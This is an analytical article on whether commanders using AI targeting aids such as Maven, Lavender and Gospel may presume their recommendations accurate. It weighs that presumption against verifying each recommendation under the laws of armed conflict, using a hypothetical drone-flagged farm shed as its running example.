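# Rebuttable presumptions of machine accuracy in military targeting decisions

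## AI targeting aids, their approval, and the rules on attack

An AI targeting aid is software that uses machine learning to find, classify, rank or recommend targets while a person decides on the attack. Several armed forces now use such software in combat. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, combines sensor reports, imagery and intelligence files and helps staff officers identify targets from them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences for it, and US forces used it to help identify targets in Iran between February and April of that year (Arms Control Association, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). In Gaza, Israel has used Lavender, which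 ranks people, and Gospel, which picks out buildings and other sites.

An AI targeting aid's recommendation identifies a particular person, vehicle or site as a target. The commander who receives it can seldom redo the work behind it, and the software is largely meant to make that unnecessary. Under one proposal, a presumption of accuracy, the commander may treat an approved system's recommendation as correct until there is evidence against it. An approved system is one that has passed the testing and legal review its armed force requires before use. Critics reply that someone must verify every recommendation. An intermediate view allows reliance only under tested conditions, meaning the places, target types, sensors and data with which testers measured the system's performance.

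### From sensor to commander

Military doctrines describe targeting as a cycle. Blanchard and Bruun's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) condenses several of them into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. The phases overlap and can lead back to earlier ones. Planning for deliberate US air operations takes 72 hours, including about 24 for developing and nominating targets. This produces a prioritised list of targets, which planners then match to weapons, aircraft and crews.

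In a hypothetical case, a drone films a farm shed outside a town for nine days. An image model trained on labelled pictures classifies a row of long tubes under a tarpaulin as rockets. Another model matches a phone detected at the shed with one that intelligence officers recorded near a launch site last year. The system combines both findings with a stored report on the shed's owner, scores the shed 0.91 as a suspected rocket store, and ranks it fourth among the day's 60 candidate targets.

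An analyst opens the entry and compares the footage and the phone match with other intelligence. The analyst can reject the entry or pass it on, perhaps with a note that a family lives 60 metres away. A legal adviser considers whether a shed used this way is a lawful target and how an attack might harm the family. The commander decides whether to attack, when, and with what weapon. Once a person has approved the attack, software may take over again. Maven, for example, automatically sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units. If the tubes are in fact irrigation pipe, everyone involved after the image model identified them has relied on its mistake.

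As far as outsiders can tell, real systems roughly follow this pattern. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes Gospel as drawing on drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Lavender scores individuals on features such as calling patterns, messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, then ranks them by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Reportedly, analysts examine the output, senior intelligence officers make the final choice of target, and separate planners decide the time and the weapon.

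Developers also decide, long before the analyst sees anything, which general types of target the system will look for, and the system's ranking affects which candidates get attention at all. Some researchers therefore dislike the usual term in the literature, "AI-enabled decision support system". Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution that the word "support" implies a benefit to human judgement that may not occur. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that such systems have moved into the core work of identifying, selecting and nominating targets.

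A targeting aid differs from an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". If an autonomous weapon mistakes irrigation pipe for rockets, it fires unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a targeting aid does no harm until a person accepts the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun add that the distinction can blur. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages without the operator. A targeting aid can come close to working like the second mode when its users approve everything it recommends. The presumption of accuracy matters only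 when a person still has a decision to make and needs to know what may count as a reason for it.

### What approval consists of

Approval has a technical part and a legal part. In testing and evaluation, engineers run the system on cases with known answers and count its successes and errors. In engineering, verification checks that the system meets its specification, and validation checks that it suits its intended use. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN consultations in Geneva, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can carry out this work, and that AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods. Human Rights Watch is an advocacy group, but academic lawyers describe similar difficulties.

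*Additional Protocol I of 1977* is the treaty that codifies most of the modern rules on attack. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, some states wanted an international body to judge new weapons when the treaty was being drafted. The idea won little support, and each state reviews its own weapons.

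More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to conduct such reviews, according to a 2019 figure that Buchan (2026) repeats in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both review new weapons. The United States says it does so as a matter of policy, not legal duty. Reviews are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough they are.

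Whether Article 36 covers targeting aids is disputed. A program that ranks sheds as possible targets does not itself injure anyone, so it is hard to call it a weapon. Buchan classifies it as a "means of warfare", a term that on one common definition includes equipment with "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. That definition excludes software that maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. In Buchan's view, it covers Lavender and Gospel because they help people identify whom and what to attack, even though people make the final decision. The ICRC reaches a similar result by treating aids built into weapon platforms as means of warfare, and aids that influence how forces use their weapons as methods of warfare. Blanchard and Bruun regard the question as open because states have not addressed it systematically.

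The United States reviews only "weapons or weapon systems", so whether its policy requires a legal review of targeting software depends largely on whether the software is an integral part of a weapon. A missile's targeting sensor clearly is, but this is much harder to decide for a program on a headquarters computer that lists targets for officers to match later with available weapons. One force's "approved system" may therefore have had a full legal review while another's has had only technical tests. A rule that presumes approved systems are accurate would treat the two alike.

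Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that when AI used in targeting is reviewed, the reviewers must also assess whether the system complies with targeting law. That seems right, because a targeting aid, unlike a rifle, does some of the sorting of people into fighters and civilians. Buchan lists several reasons why this assessment is hard. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network gives the outputs it does. The training data may be incomplete, biased or synthetic. A system that keeps learning after approval can change its behaviour, and an enemy can alter an object's appearance so that the system mistakes a school bus for a military transport.

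Reviewers who remain unsatisfied can refuse approval or attach conditions, such as confining the system to stable and predictable environments. Approval therefore often covers only some uses. On Buchan's reading, a material change to the system requires a new review, but the state need not review it continuously. Some states and scholars would go further. Australia's guidance, for example, extends the review of autonomous weapons through their whole service life.

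### The rules on attack

The commander's duties come from a different part of the same treaty. The basic one is distinction, which ethicists call discrimination. Article 48 requires the parties always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids making civilians the object of attack, except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Article 52(2) defines a military objective by two conditions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A shed full of rockets normally meets both conditions, but it would meet neither if it were full of pipe instead.

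For uncertain cases there is a rule of doubt, or presumption of civilian status. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) does the same for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship: in case of doubt the attacker must presume that the enemy is not putting them to military use. (The United States has its own rule on civilian status in its law-of-war manual.)

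An attack may be unlawful even if the system has correctly recommended a military objective as the target. The rule of proportionality in Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Expected harm to the family 60 metres from the shed counts in this assessment.

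Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it. Under Article 57(2)(b), they must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A speaker at a Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) described precautions as a continuous obligation on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take them, lasting up to and sometimes into the attack.

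What the rules on precautions require depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". Quéguiner (2006), a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that armed forces need not do the objectively impossible, but must do more than merely what is possible for them. That standard is hard to apply as it stands. Quéguiner's more useful explanation is that a force need not own the most modern reconnaissance equipment, but must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to it. When the United Kingdom signed the treaty, it interpreted "feasible" as covering all the circumstances, including those relevant to the success of military operations. Critics feared that this would let military interests override humanitarian ones, and the British government added humanitarian considerations to its wording when it ratified the treaty.

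Quéguiner's article predates machine recommendations, but several of its conclusions bear on them. A commander may attack only when convinced, on all the information at hand, that the target is military. Suspicion is not enough, and a commander in doubt must first get more information. Commanders nearly always depend on indirect reports, so they are not legally required to know the target first-hand. The intelligence service is responsible for bad information, and the commander is responsible for a wrong decision made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. Those further down the chain of command cannot simply assume that the planners were right. For example, a tank driver ordered to fire on a bridge must at least suspend the attack on seeing that fleeing civilians have taken shelter under it.

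A mistaken attack is therefore a violation if the commander was negligent, but not if the mistake was honest and the commander took all feasible precautions. Military lawyers judge this by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, though the phrase "reasonable commander" does not occur in the treaty's articles on attack. The standard rules out hindsight, so a commander who attacked on good evidence is not at fault because the rockets turned out to be pipe, and one who attacked on a hunch is not excused by having guessed right. The available information has to include what a reasonable officer would have asked for, because otherwise commanders could avoid fault by not asking. An officer using a targeting aid, for example, might need to ask when the images were taken and where the system was tested.

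### What a rebuttable presumption does

A presumption requires a decision-maker to treat a fact as true, without proof of it, once someone has shown a more basic fact. If the presumption is rebuttable, contrary evidence can defeat it. Many courts, for instance, presume that a letter arrived if it was correctly addressed and posted.

How easily a presumption can be rebutted depends on which burden it assigns. For example, a mailed letter may be presumed to have arrived, but the addressee testifies that it never came. If the addressee has only a burden of producing evidence, that testimony is enough to remove the presumption, and the judge weighs all the evidence without it. If the addressee has a burden of persuasion, they must convince the judge that the letter probably did not arrive, and they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced.

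*Additional Protocol I of 1977* contains presumptions of this type, including those in Articles 52(3) and 45(1). Article 45(1) applies to a person who has taken part in hostilities and fallen into enemy hands. If that person claims prisoner-of-war status or appears entitled to it, the captor must presume that they have it. If there is doubt, the protection continues until a competent tribunal has decided. The article specifies the basic facts, the presumed fact, and who may end the presumption.

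For a presumption of accuracy, the basic fact would be that the system is approved, and the presumed fact would be that its recommendation is correct. Rebutting evidence would be information that ends the commander's right to rely on the presumption. Suppose the analyst notices a tractor delivering more tubes to the shed. The same footage could lead to opposite decisions, depending on which burden applies. Under a burden of production, this credible sign of farming use is enough, and the commander must verify the target without relying on the presumption. Under a burden of persuasion, the analyst has to show that the shed is probably not a rocket store, perhaps within twenty minutes.

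A presumption of accuracy in targeting also differs from one in court because the people it endangers cannot contest it. The addressee of a letter has every reason to come forward and a chance to do so, but the family beside the shed does not even know there is anything to contest. Contrary evidence can reach the commander in time only from the attacking side's analysts, other sensors, and records of the system's past errors. If nobody were obliged to look for that evidence, the presumption would hardly ever be rebutted. It would also help to permit an attack, whereas the treaty's presumptions in Articles 45 and 52 protect people when the facts are unclear.

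### Three claims about one shed

"The system is accurate" can mean several things, and arguments about reliance often slide from one to another.

It can mean that the system works as designed. Engineers call this reliability, which Blanchard and Bruun define as functioning as intended for a given time in a given environment. In the invented case, the software read the images, matched the phones and computed the score without a fault. A badly conceived system can also be reliable. If its developers trained it to treat long tubes near a suspicious phone as a sign of rockets, it will flag irrigation pipe near such a phone while working as designed.

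It can also mean that the system is accurate in general, with mostly correct classifications across a set of cases. This statistical claim holds for cases like those in the set, but it is hard to tell how much can be inferred from it about any one target. Buchan adds that if there is no technical explanation for a system's good test record in telling combatants from civilians, that record may be "more luck than judgement".

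Accuracy can also mean that a particular recommendation is true, for example that the shed it identifies holds rockets today. Only this claim answers the question in Article 57(2)(a)(i), which concerns the particular objective under attack. The system's general accuracy is evidence for the claim, sometimes strong evidence, but a system that is right about nearly every shed can still be wrong about this one. A recommendation that was correct yesterday can also be wrong today if someone has moved the rockets.

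Lawyers faced the gap between a measure's overall record and its result in a single case before machine learning was involved. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal wrote that precautions that work "in a very high percentage of cases" are not necessarily inadequate just because they sometimes fail. Quéguiner cautions that a single case may still involve a violation even if the measure has generally worked.

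Testing is relevant to the first two claims, and legal review addresses whether a force may use the system and for what. Neither the testers nor the reviewers have looked at the shed, but the presumption of accuracy would allow a commander to draw a conclusion about it from their findings.

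## The case for relying on an approved system

In *AI-Augmented Targeting and Reining in the Law of the Horse*, Captain Christopher Lin, a US Army lawyer, asks when a commander is justified in relying on a machine's output. Lin expects several factors to push commanders towards relying on it when they decide whether to use force, and accepts that reliance at that stage may be unavoidable. Lin would justify it through good practice earlier in the targeting process. Even then, Lin opposes automatic deference. Commanders should use their own judgement, and question or reject an output if circumstances indicate it is inaccurate.

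For the farm shed, the earlier steps might include testing the image model on irrigation equipment, keeping the phone records current, and teaching analysts the model's usual mistakes. If the force has done all this, the commander can start from the recommendation and look for evidence against it, such as the tractor delivering more tubes. The commander will probably rely on the recommendation even if the force has done none of this, but would not be justified in doing so.

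Lin's phrase is "justifiable human reliance". None of these writers states a rebuttable presumption of accuracy as a rule, but one can be reconstructed from this argument and those below. The presumption is somewhat stronger than Lin's position because approval alone is enough to establish it, while justified reliance could also depend on what happens after approval, such as the upkeep of the phone records. Under both versions, if the pressures on commanders are strong enough to make reliance unavoidable, they may also stop a commander from rejecting a bad output, a problem that psychologists study as automation bias.

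### Munitions, sensors and staff reports

Commanders already depend on equipment they cannot check for themselves. Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, gives the example of a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions and kills civilians. The soldier who fired it is not criminally responsible if he did not suspect a fault. In effect, he may assume that the missile works until something suggests otherwise. Defenders of reliance can argue that the same assumption should apply to a tested targeting aid.

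Supporters of relying on an approved system can make the same argument about sensors. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), a two-part analysis by Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an artillery officer and law student, deals with counterfire, or firing at enemy artillery. US units rely mainly on the Q-53 radar, which tracks incoming shells back to the point they came from. The radar shows where a gun was when it fired, but not what is around the gun or whether the crew has since moved it. A newer AI system called TITAN is meant to combine the radar's location with other intelligence and an assessment of confidence. If a commander may sometimes fire on the radar's location alone, it would be odd to forbid firing on the same location when there is more evidence for it.

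This shows that reliance is normal, but not that it is safe. A Georgia Tech article on American targeting (2026) describes how Vietnamese decoys often misled Igloo White, a US sensor network of the Vietnam War. In a passage about people giving too much weight to automated decisions, it also mentions the US cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Heller cites the same disaster as a case of too little trust, because the crew of the *Vincennes* ignored information from the ship's Aegis combat system that the aircraft was climbing. Since the incident is used to support both views, it should probably not count for much as evidence for either.

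The comparison with munitions has a more basic weakness. A missile's guidance takes it to coordinates that somebody has chosen, and works equally well whether the shed there holds rockets or pipe, whereas a targeting aid helps choose the coordinates. The aid's failures can also be harder to notice. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's report, warns that the performance of such software degrades "unpredictably and without warning" outside its training conditions, while the outputs remain confident. Crews usually find out when a missile misses, but nobody may ever find out that the shed held pipe, especially after a bomb has destroyed it.

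Staff intelligence is a closer comparison, because analysts and informants also tell commanders what to attack. The law already lets commanders act on indirect reports, and an informant's mind is no easier to inspect than a neural network. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft objects that the law assumes an attacker can state the factual basis for believing a target was a military objective, and that an opaque model's score does not provide that basis.

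That objection is strong if the score is all the commander has. In the shed case, however, the commander could point to the footage, the phone match and the report on the owner without knowing how the software arrived at 0.91. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the system provides its evidence along with its conclusion, and whether anyone reviews that evidence.

NATO intelligence staffs grade the source of a report from A to F for reliability and, separately, the report from 1 to 6 for credibility, since a reliable source can deliver an improbable report. Approving a targeting aid is like giving it a letter grade. A presumption of accuracy would also give each of its reports a number before anyone had examined it. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, raises a related difficulty with AI that helps commanders plan, since a plan may succeed even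 though it rests on spurious correlations, or fail even though it was the best one available.

### What the commander knew at the time

Another argument for reliance comes from the way courts judge mistakes. In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic's German army was retreating through Finnmark in northern Norway. Expecting Soviet forces to pursue him, he had his troops remove the population and destroy their houses. The Soviet army did not follow in strength. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg later tried him with other generals in the Hostages case. Its 1948 judgment found that, in hindsight, there had been no military need for the destruction. It nevertheless acquitted him on that charge, because the situation as he saw it at the time could honestly have led him to think the destruction necessary. (The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.)

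Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* similarly requires commanders to decide in good faith and on the information available to them. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* adds that the reasonable commander standard is relatively subjective and gives those who apply it significant discretion.

A defender of reliance would argue that the commander had a recommendation from an approved system and no sign that it was wrong, which is better evidence than many commanders in past wars had.

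The argument protects an honest commander from being judged in hindsight, but it is less useful for deciding what the commander should do beforehand. The tribunal asked whether Rendulic could have reached his conclusion after considering the relevant factors and possibilities, so the rule assumes that the commander has exercised some judgement. Rendulic had also formed his own view of the Soviet threat, while a commander who accepts a score of 0.91 without looking at the footage has done much less. The rule also doesn't settle how much a commander must ask about a recommendation, which is the point in dispute.

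The Lieber Institute analysis of counterfire assumes that the armed forces have developed their systems lawfully under Defense Department policy and review, which favours reliance. It then examines what good faith still requires of the people who use those systems.

Ezekannagha argues that good faith protects commanders from being judged in hindsight but also obliges them to consider relevant information that is accessible and usable. AI expands what counts as accessible, because it can sort in minutes material that a staff could not have read in time. Commanders need not accept every recommendation, but Ezekannagha thinks they fall short of the rule unless they become familiar with how the systems work and fit them properly into their planning. The analysis leaves open the harder question of whether a commander who does not use an available system at all has failed to assess the available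 information in good faith.

Most of the practical advice concerns what units should do before a target appears. They should regularly check the system's inputs, including its target databases and the commander's guidance, and make someone at each level of command responsible for keeping them current. Users need training to recognise flawed or incomplete inputs, followed by regular exercises and certification. Written procedures should specify who may approve changes to no-strike lists, estimates of civilian harm and the software's logic for matching weapons to targets.

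Lin has earlier steps like these in mind, and they show how little approval covers by itself. A system can pass its review in January and be using an outdated no-strike list in June. A commander's honesty was enough to acquit Rendulic, but it would not correct the list. Ezekannagha warns that units that let such procedures lapse risk systemic violations even where individual commanders act in good faith.

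Other writers also expect commanders to understand something of the system. An article in the legal magazine *JUSTICE* suggests that commanders start by learning which data the system uses, how it weights them and where the data are vulnerable, and recommends simulations in which commanders practise spotting anomalies. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets a commander's duty of "appropriate care" as requiring conscious decisions that suit the context and take into account the system's function, the target and the environment. A commander who knew only that the system had passed its review would find either standard hard to meet, although neither requires commanders to redo the machine's work.

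### The cost of checking

Counterfire leaves very little time for checks, and a long check can itself lead to deaths. In an example from the Lieber Institute analysis, a rocket needs about a minute to reach an enemy gun 50 kilometres away. Confirming the detection, clearing the airspace, getting approval and sending the order take another one or two minutes at best. If the gun crew drives off in the meantime, the rocket hits an empty position, or whatever has since moved into it. The crew can then fire again, perhaps at the commander's own troops or at a town.

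General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, told Breaking Defense (2021) that as a commander in Afghanistan he had made life-and-death decisions around a map board with his staff officers and a lawyer. He expected that commanders in a highly automated war would not have even 30 seconds to decide this way.

The number of targets is a separate problem. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in a sworn declaration, reported by Task & Purpose, that US forces used AI to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets in Iran within 96 hours. That is about one target every three minutes. General Kurilla, the former head of US Central Command, told ABC 17 News that the command had built a system that could strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours.

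A rough calculation suggests that a force could check every target fully, even at that rate. If each target takes an analyst three hours, a thousand targets a day would take 3,000 hours, or 375 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That is far fewer than the 2,000 people who did comparable targeting work in Iraq in 2003. The 20-person cell that the software has made possible would be too small, but the force could use some of the labour the system saves to check its results.

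More analysts would not help with the two-minute window, however, so the argument for reliance is strongest there. Reliance is also easier to justify in counterfire because enemy artillery is a military objective by its nature, which leaves the main doubts as whether the gun is still there and what is around it. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, the law accepts fewer precautions when a unit has to respond to guns that have just fired than when it plans an attack on enemy guns in advance, because planning makes more checks feasible. A drone has watched the farm shed for nine days, so the commander can hardly claim a lack of time unless there are signs that someone is about to move or launch the rockets.

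Attacking forces also sometimes create their own time pressure. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) uses the phrase "mass precision" for faster targeting on a larger scale under a promise of accuracy, and warns that shorter decision cycles and larger target lists leave less room for careful review. A force that chooses to attack a thousand sites in a day is responsible for much of its own haste. It may have good military reasons to hurry, such as destroying missiles before the enemy can launch them, but those reasons have to apply to the targets in question. They do not make it urgent to attack a warehouse on the same list that will still be standing next week.

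### Would a more accurate machine create a duty to use it?

The moral argument for reliance is that if people working without the machine would kill more civilians, declining to use it only appears cautious. Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, has made this argument at length about autonomous weapons. Much of it also applies to targeting aids, though Heller mainly compares machines with soldiers rather than two ways of using a machine's advice.

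Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Real soldiers are tired and frightened, and prone to biases that training hardly reduces. Heller cites one estimate that misidentification caused half of civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and another that it caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Heller concludes that, as sensors and AI improve, machines will eventually comply with the law of war better than humans do.

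Heller's alternative to human control during an attack, "meaningful human certification", comes from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before the fighting, when they have time to think, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as soldiers could. Like Lin's idea, this has people do the careful work early, which justifies relying on the weapon later. It is probably the best available theory of why approval should carry some weight at the moment of attack.

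Marta Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, rejects setting humans against machines, because armed forces mostly combine the two. People select and label the training data and decide which patterns of behaviour will count as suspicious. The software's output then shapes what other people notice and decide. Suppose a labeller marks pictures of irrigation pipe as rockets, the model flags a shed where pipe is stored, and a hurried analyst passes the flag on. Calling the result either a human error or a machine error would leave out part of what happened. Bo therefore wants to examine the errors of the whole system of people and software.

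Bo also doubts that anyone has the figures for a fair comparison. An accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, and states have not agreed on how much error is tolerable. Heller's casualty figures give the share of the harm that came from misidentification, not how often soldiers misidentify a target, so they do not supply the missing human error rate.

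Heller (2025) replies in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that the objection about testing also applies to people, since no army can train its soldiers for every situation or expose them in training to a realistic fear of death. A machine can be trained far more often and does not need exposure to that fear. Bo worries that decision aids "hamper" their users by shaping their choices. Heller responds that an aid would "enable" soldiers if it helped them identify targets more accurately, and regards whether aids hamper or enable their users as an empirical question.

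Heller seems right that people's errors belong in the comparison, and Bo seems right about what to compare. Human and machine errors are entangled, but a force can still measure how well its staff perform with and without the system. The result describes the staff and software together. An image model's laboratory score does not show how often its users will attack the wrong target.

Better results with the system would not be enough to establish a presumption of accuracy. Suppose that in every 1,000 attacks, staff working alone hit 80 civilian sites by mistake, staff who accept every recommendation hit 50, and staff who check the recommendations hit 30. On these invented figures, the force ought to use the system and check its recommendations. The duty to use the system would become a reason to trust it unchecked only if checking brought no improvement, or caused delays that did more harm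 than the errors it caught would have done.

Some advocates for protecting civilians want armed forces to use these tools. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, said that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, but insisted that humans must remain accountable. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, using AI can itself be a feasible precaution, though the law does not require any particular technology. A system used as a precaution might search for a clinic near the shed, or for signs that the tubes are pipe.

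Heller is more cautious about the present than the 2023 prediction might suggest. An autonomous weapon is permissible in a given combat situation only if it can comply with the law there at least as well as soldiers can, and the state that wants to use it always bears the burden of showing that it can. Heller thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities. The same approach would support relying on targeting aids for particular kinds of target in particular settings, after the state had produced its evidence.

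Heller also warns that people may disregard a machine that is right. If a commander disregards a correct finding that the shed holds rockets, the rockets survive and may kill someone later, but a commander who disregards a correct finding that it holds pipe may attack and kill the family 60 metres away for nothing. The *Vincennes* crew made the second kind of mistake. A presumption of accuracy would not have helped them, because it applies only to recommendations that something is a target.

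## The case for verifying every recommendation

Opponents of a presumption of accuracy can grant that an approved system is right nine times in ten and still hold that a commander must look for signs of error before each attack. They use "verification" to mean looking for evidence about the particular target, beyond the system's recommendation, that could expose a mistake. Verification in this sense does not require anyone to repeat the software's work.

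### Where a recommendation can go wrong

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, examines the whole process to find the points at which a civilian could become a target by mistake. Most legal writing on precautions with targeting aids concentrates instead on the person who gives final approval. Wolf's analysis has three stages: legal qualification, classification, and identification and location.

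A person is a better example than a shed because a person moves. Suppose the system that flagged the farm shed also recommends as a target a lorry driver who only delivers irrigation pipe to the farm. It scores him 0.90 as a member of an armed group's rocket unit, and two days later another program reports that he is at home.

Legal qualification settles which kinds of people the force may attack. Before the software examined anyone, lawyers and commanders decided that active members of the rocket unit were lawful targets. If they defined the class too broadly, for example by including everyone who sells the group food, the software could apply the definition perfectly and still list civilians as targets. A presumption that the software is accurate would not cover that mistake. The precaution at this stage is to check the definition against the law. Wolf finds little sign that armed forces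 use AI for this step, so it needs the same care as in any other attack.

Classification determines whether the driver belongs to the class. If a camera filmed him loading rockets, the system would detect what makes him a target. Usually it relies on proxy features, which only correlate with membership. A uniform is a proxy too, generally a very good one, but members of armed groups seldom wear uniforms. The software therefore combines weaker signs. The driver often changes phones, has moved house twice, and belongs to a chat group with a known fighter.

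Wolf's invented example has ten such signs. A person who shows all ten has a 90% probability of being a member. With nine, the probability falls to 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing, and with eight it might be 70%. One strong contrary sign could reduce the probability to 0.1%.

Many of the possible precautions fall to people who will never see the driver's file. They should first measure how often the combination of signs picks out civilians, because without that figure nobody can tell what further precautions would achieve. Halving the errors removes ten mistakes per hundred recommendations if two in ten are wrong, but only one per two hundred if one in a hundred is wrong.

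The force can also choose better signs, use a slower method that makes fewer errors, or require a closer match. Requiring a closer match lets more real targets escape. Wolf supposes that 99% of people who match completely are targets, but that half of the real targets do not match completely and so escape. If the force accepts a 90% match, it will find more fighters but also wrongly classify more civilians.

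An operator then has to confirm or reject the classification. The operator can read the driver's entry and judge whether it looks right, which Wolf calls a human plausibility test, or check evidence the software has not used, such as an irrigation supplier's delivery records. The delivery records are more likely to expose the mistake, because a plausibility test relies on the same phones and addresses that misled the software.

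Identification and location establish that the man in the house is the driver. If the program follows his phone and he has lent it to his brother, the attack will kill his brother. Possible precautions are a second means of recognising him, such as footage of his face, and a stricter standard for issuing the alert. A force that picks people out of data and finds them later must establish both that the person it picked is a member of the group and that the person it has found is the same one. Soldiers who meet someone on the battlefield normally need to establish only that he is a member of the group or that he is the man they are looking for.

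Article 57 does not mention these stages, but Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers all of them, because carelessness at one stage could otherwise cancel careful work at another. A force might study a factory thoroughly and then bomb it from so high that the crew cannot tell it from similar factories nearby. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after misidentifying it as a different building.

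The errors of the two programs also compound. If classification is right in 90% of cases, identification is right in 95%, and their errors are independent, both will be right in 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of cases. About one attack in seven would then rest on a mistake, a higher error rate than either program has in testing.

### Numbers and proportionality

Even if the driver is carrying rockets, the commander must still decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that targeting aids may reduce this decision to a calculation. The law requires a judgement about a particular situation, made by someone who can weigh legal and ethical considerations. Dorsey fears that the systems' casualty estimates, blast radii and risk scores will lead commanders to neglect considerations that nobody has put into numbers.

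The habit is older than AI. One of Dorsey's examples is the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior officer. Suppose the cutoff is five and the software predicts four deaths in the driver's house. The commander may then approve the strike alone. But four deaths may still be excessive for killing one lorry driver, and the force might be able to attack him alone on the road the next morning. Under pressure, a commander could easily take "below the cutoff" to mean "acceptable".

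A commander without an estimate would have to guess, and a guess that one person will die might be worse than a calculation that four will. Dorsey accepts that such tools can improve commanders' situational awareness and sometimes help prevent violations. How far numbers displace judgement depends on how their users behave.

Dorsey's argument also supports the narrower conclusion that approving a system cannot show that it judges accurately whether expected deaths are "excessive". This conclusion does not depend on how commanders behave. Testers can compare estimates of deaths with what happened in past strikes, but they have no comparable record of correct answers for "excessive". A presumption of accuracy might still distort the commander's judgement indirectly. The military advantage of the strike depends on who the driver is, and there is one chance in ten that he has nothing to do with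 rockets. A commander who presumes the recommendation correct will ignore that chance and overestimate the military advantage to be weighed against the four deaths.

### Haste of the attacker's own making

In 2025 British forces tested ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, during a NATO exercise in Estonia. Its promoters said it could shorten the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch cites the trial in its June 2026 briefing as an example of the speed that armed forces want from AI. The organisation accepts that which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including operational constraints, but argues that an attacker may not create time pressure and then use it to excuse missing precautions. By that reasoning, a force that adopts a method leaving one minute for the driver's file cannot blame a poor check on lack of time.

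This seems to conflict with Wolf, who counts slower checks as a real military disadvantage if they mean the same staff can process fewer targets. The two positions are compatible if only facts about the particular target count as reasons for haste, such as evidence that the driver is about to disappear.

Human Rights Watch also wants a moratorium. With Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, it calls on states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until rules and safeguards are in place. These would include reliable and lawfully gathered data, outputs that people can explain and trace, and a speed and scale that users can mentally cope with.

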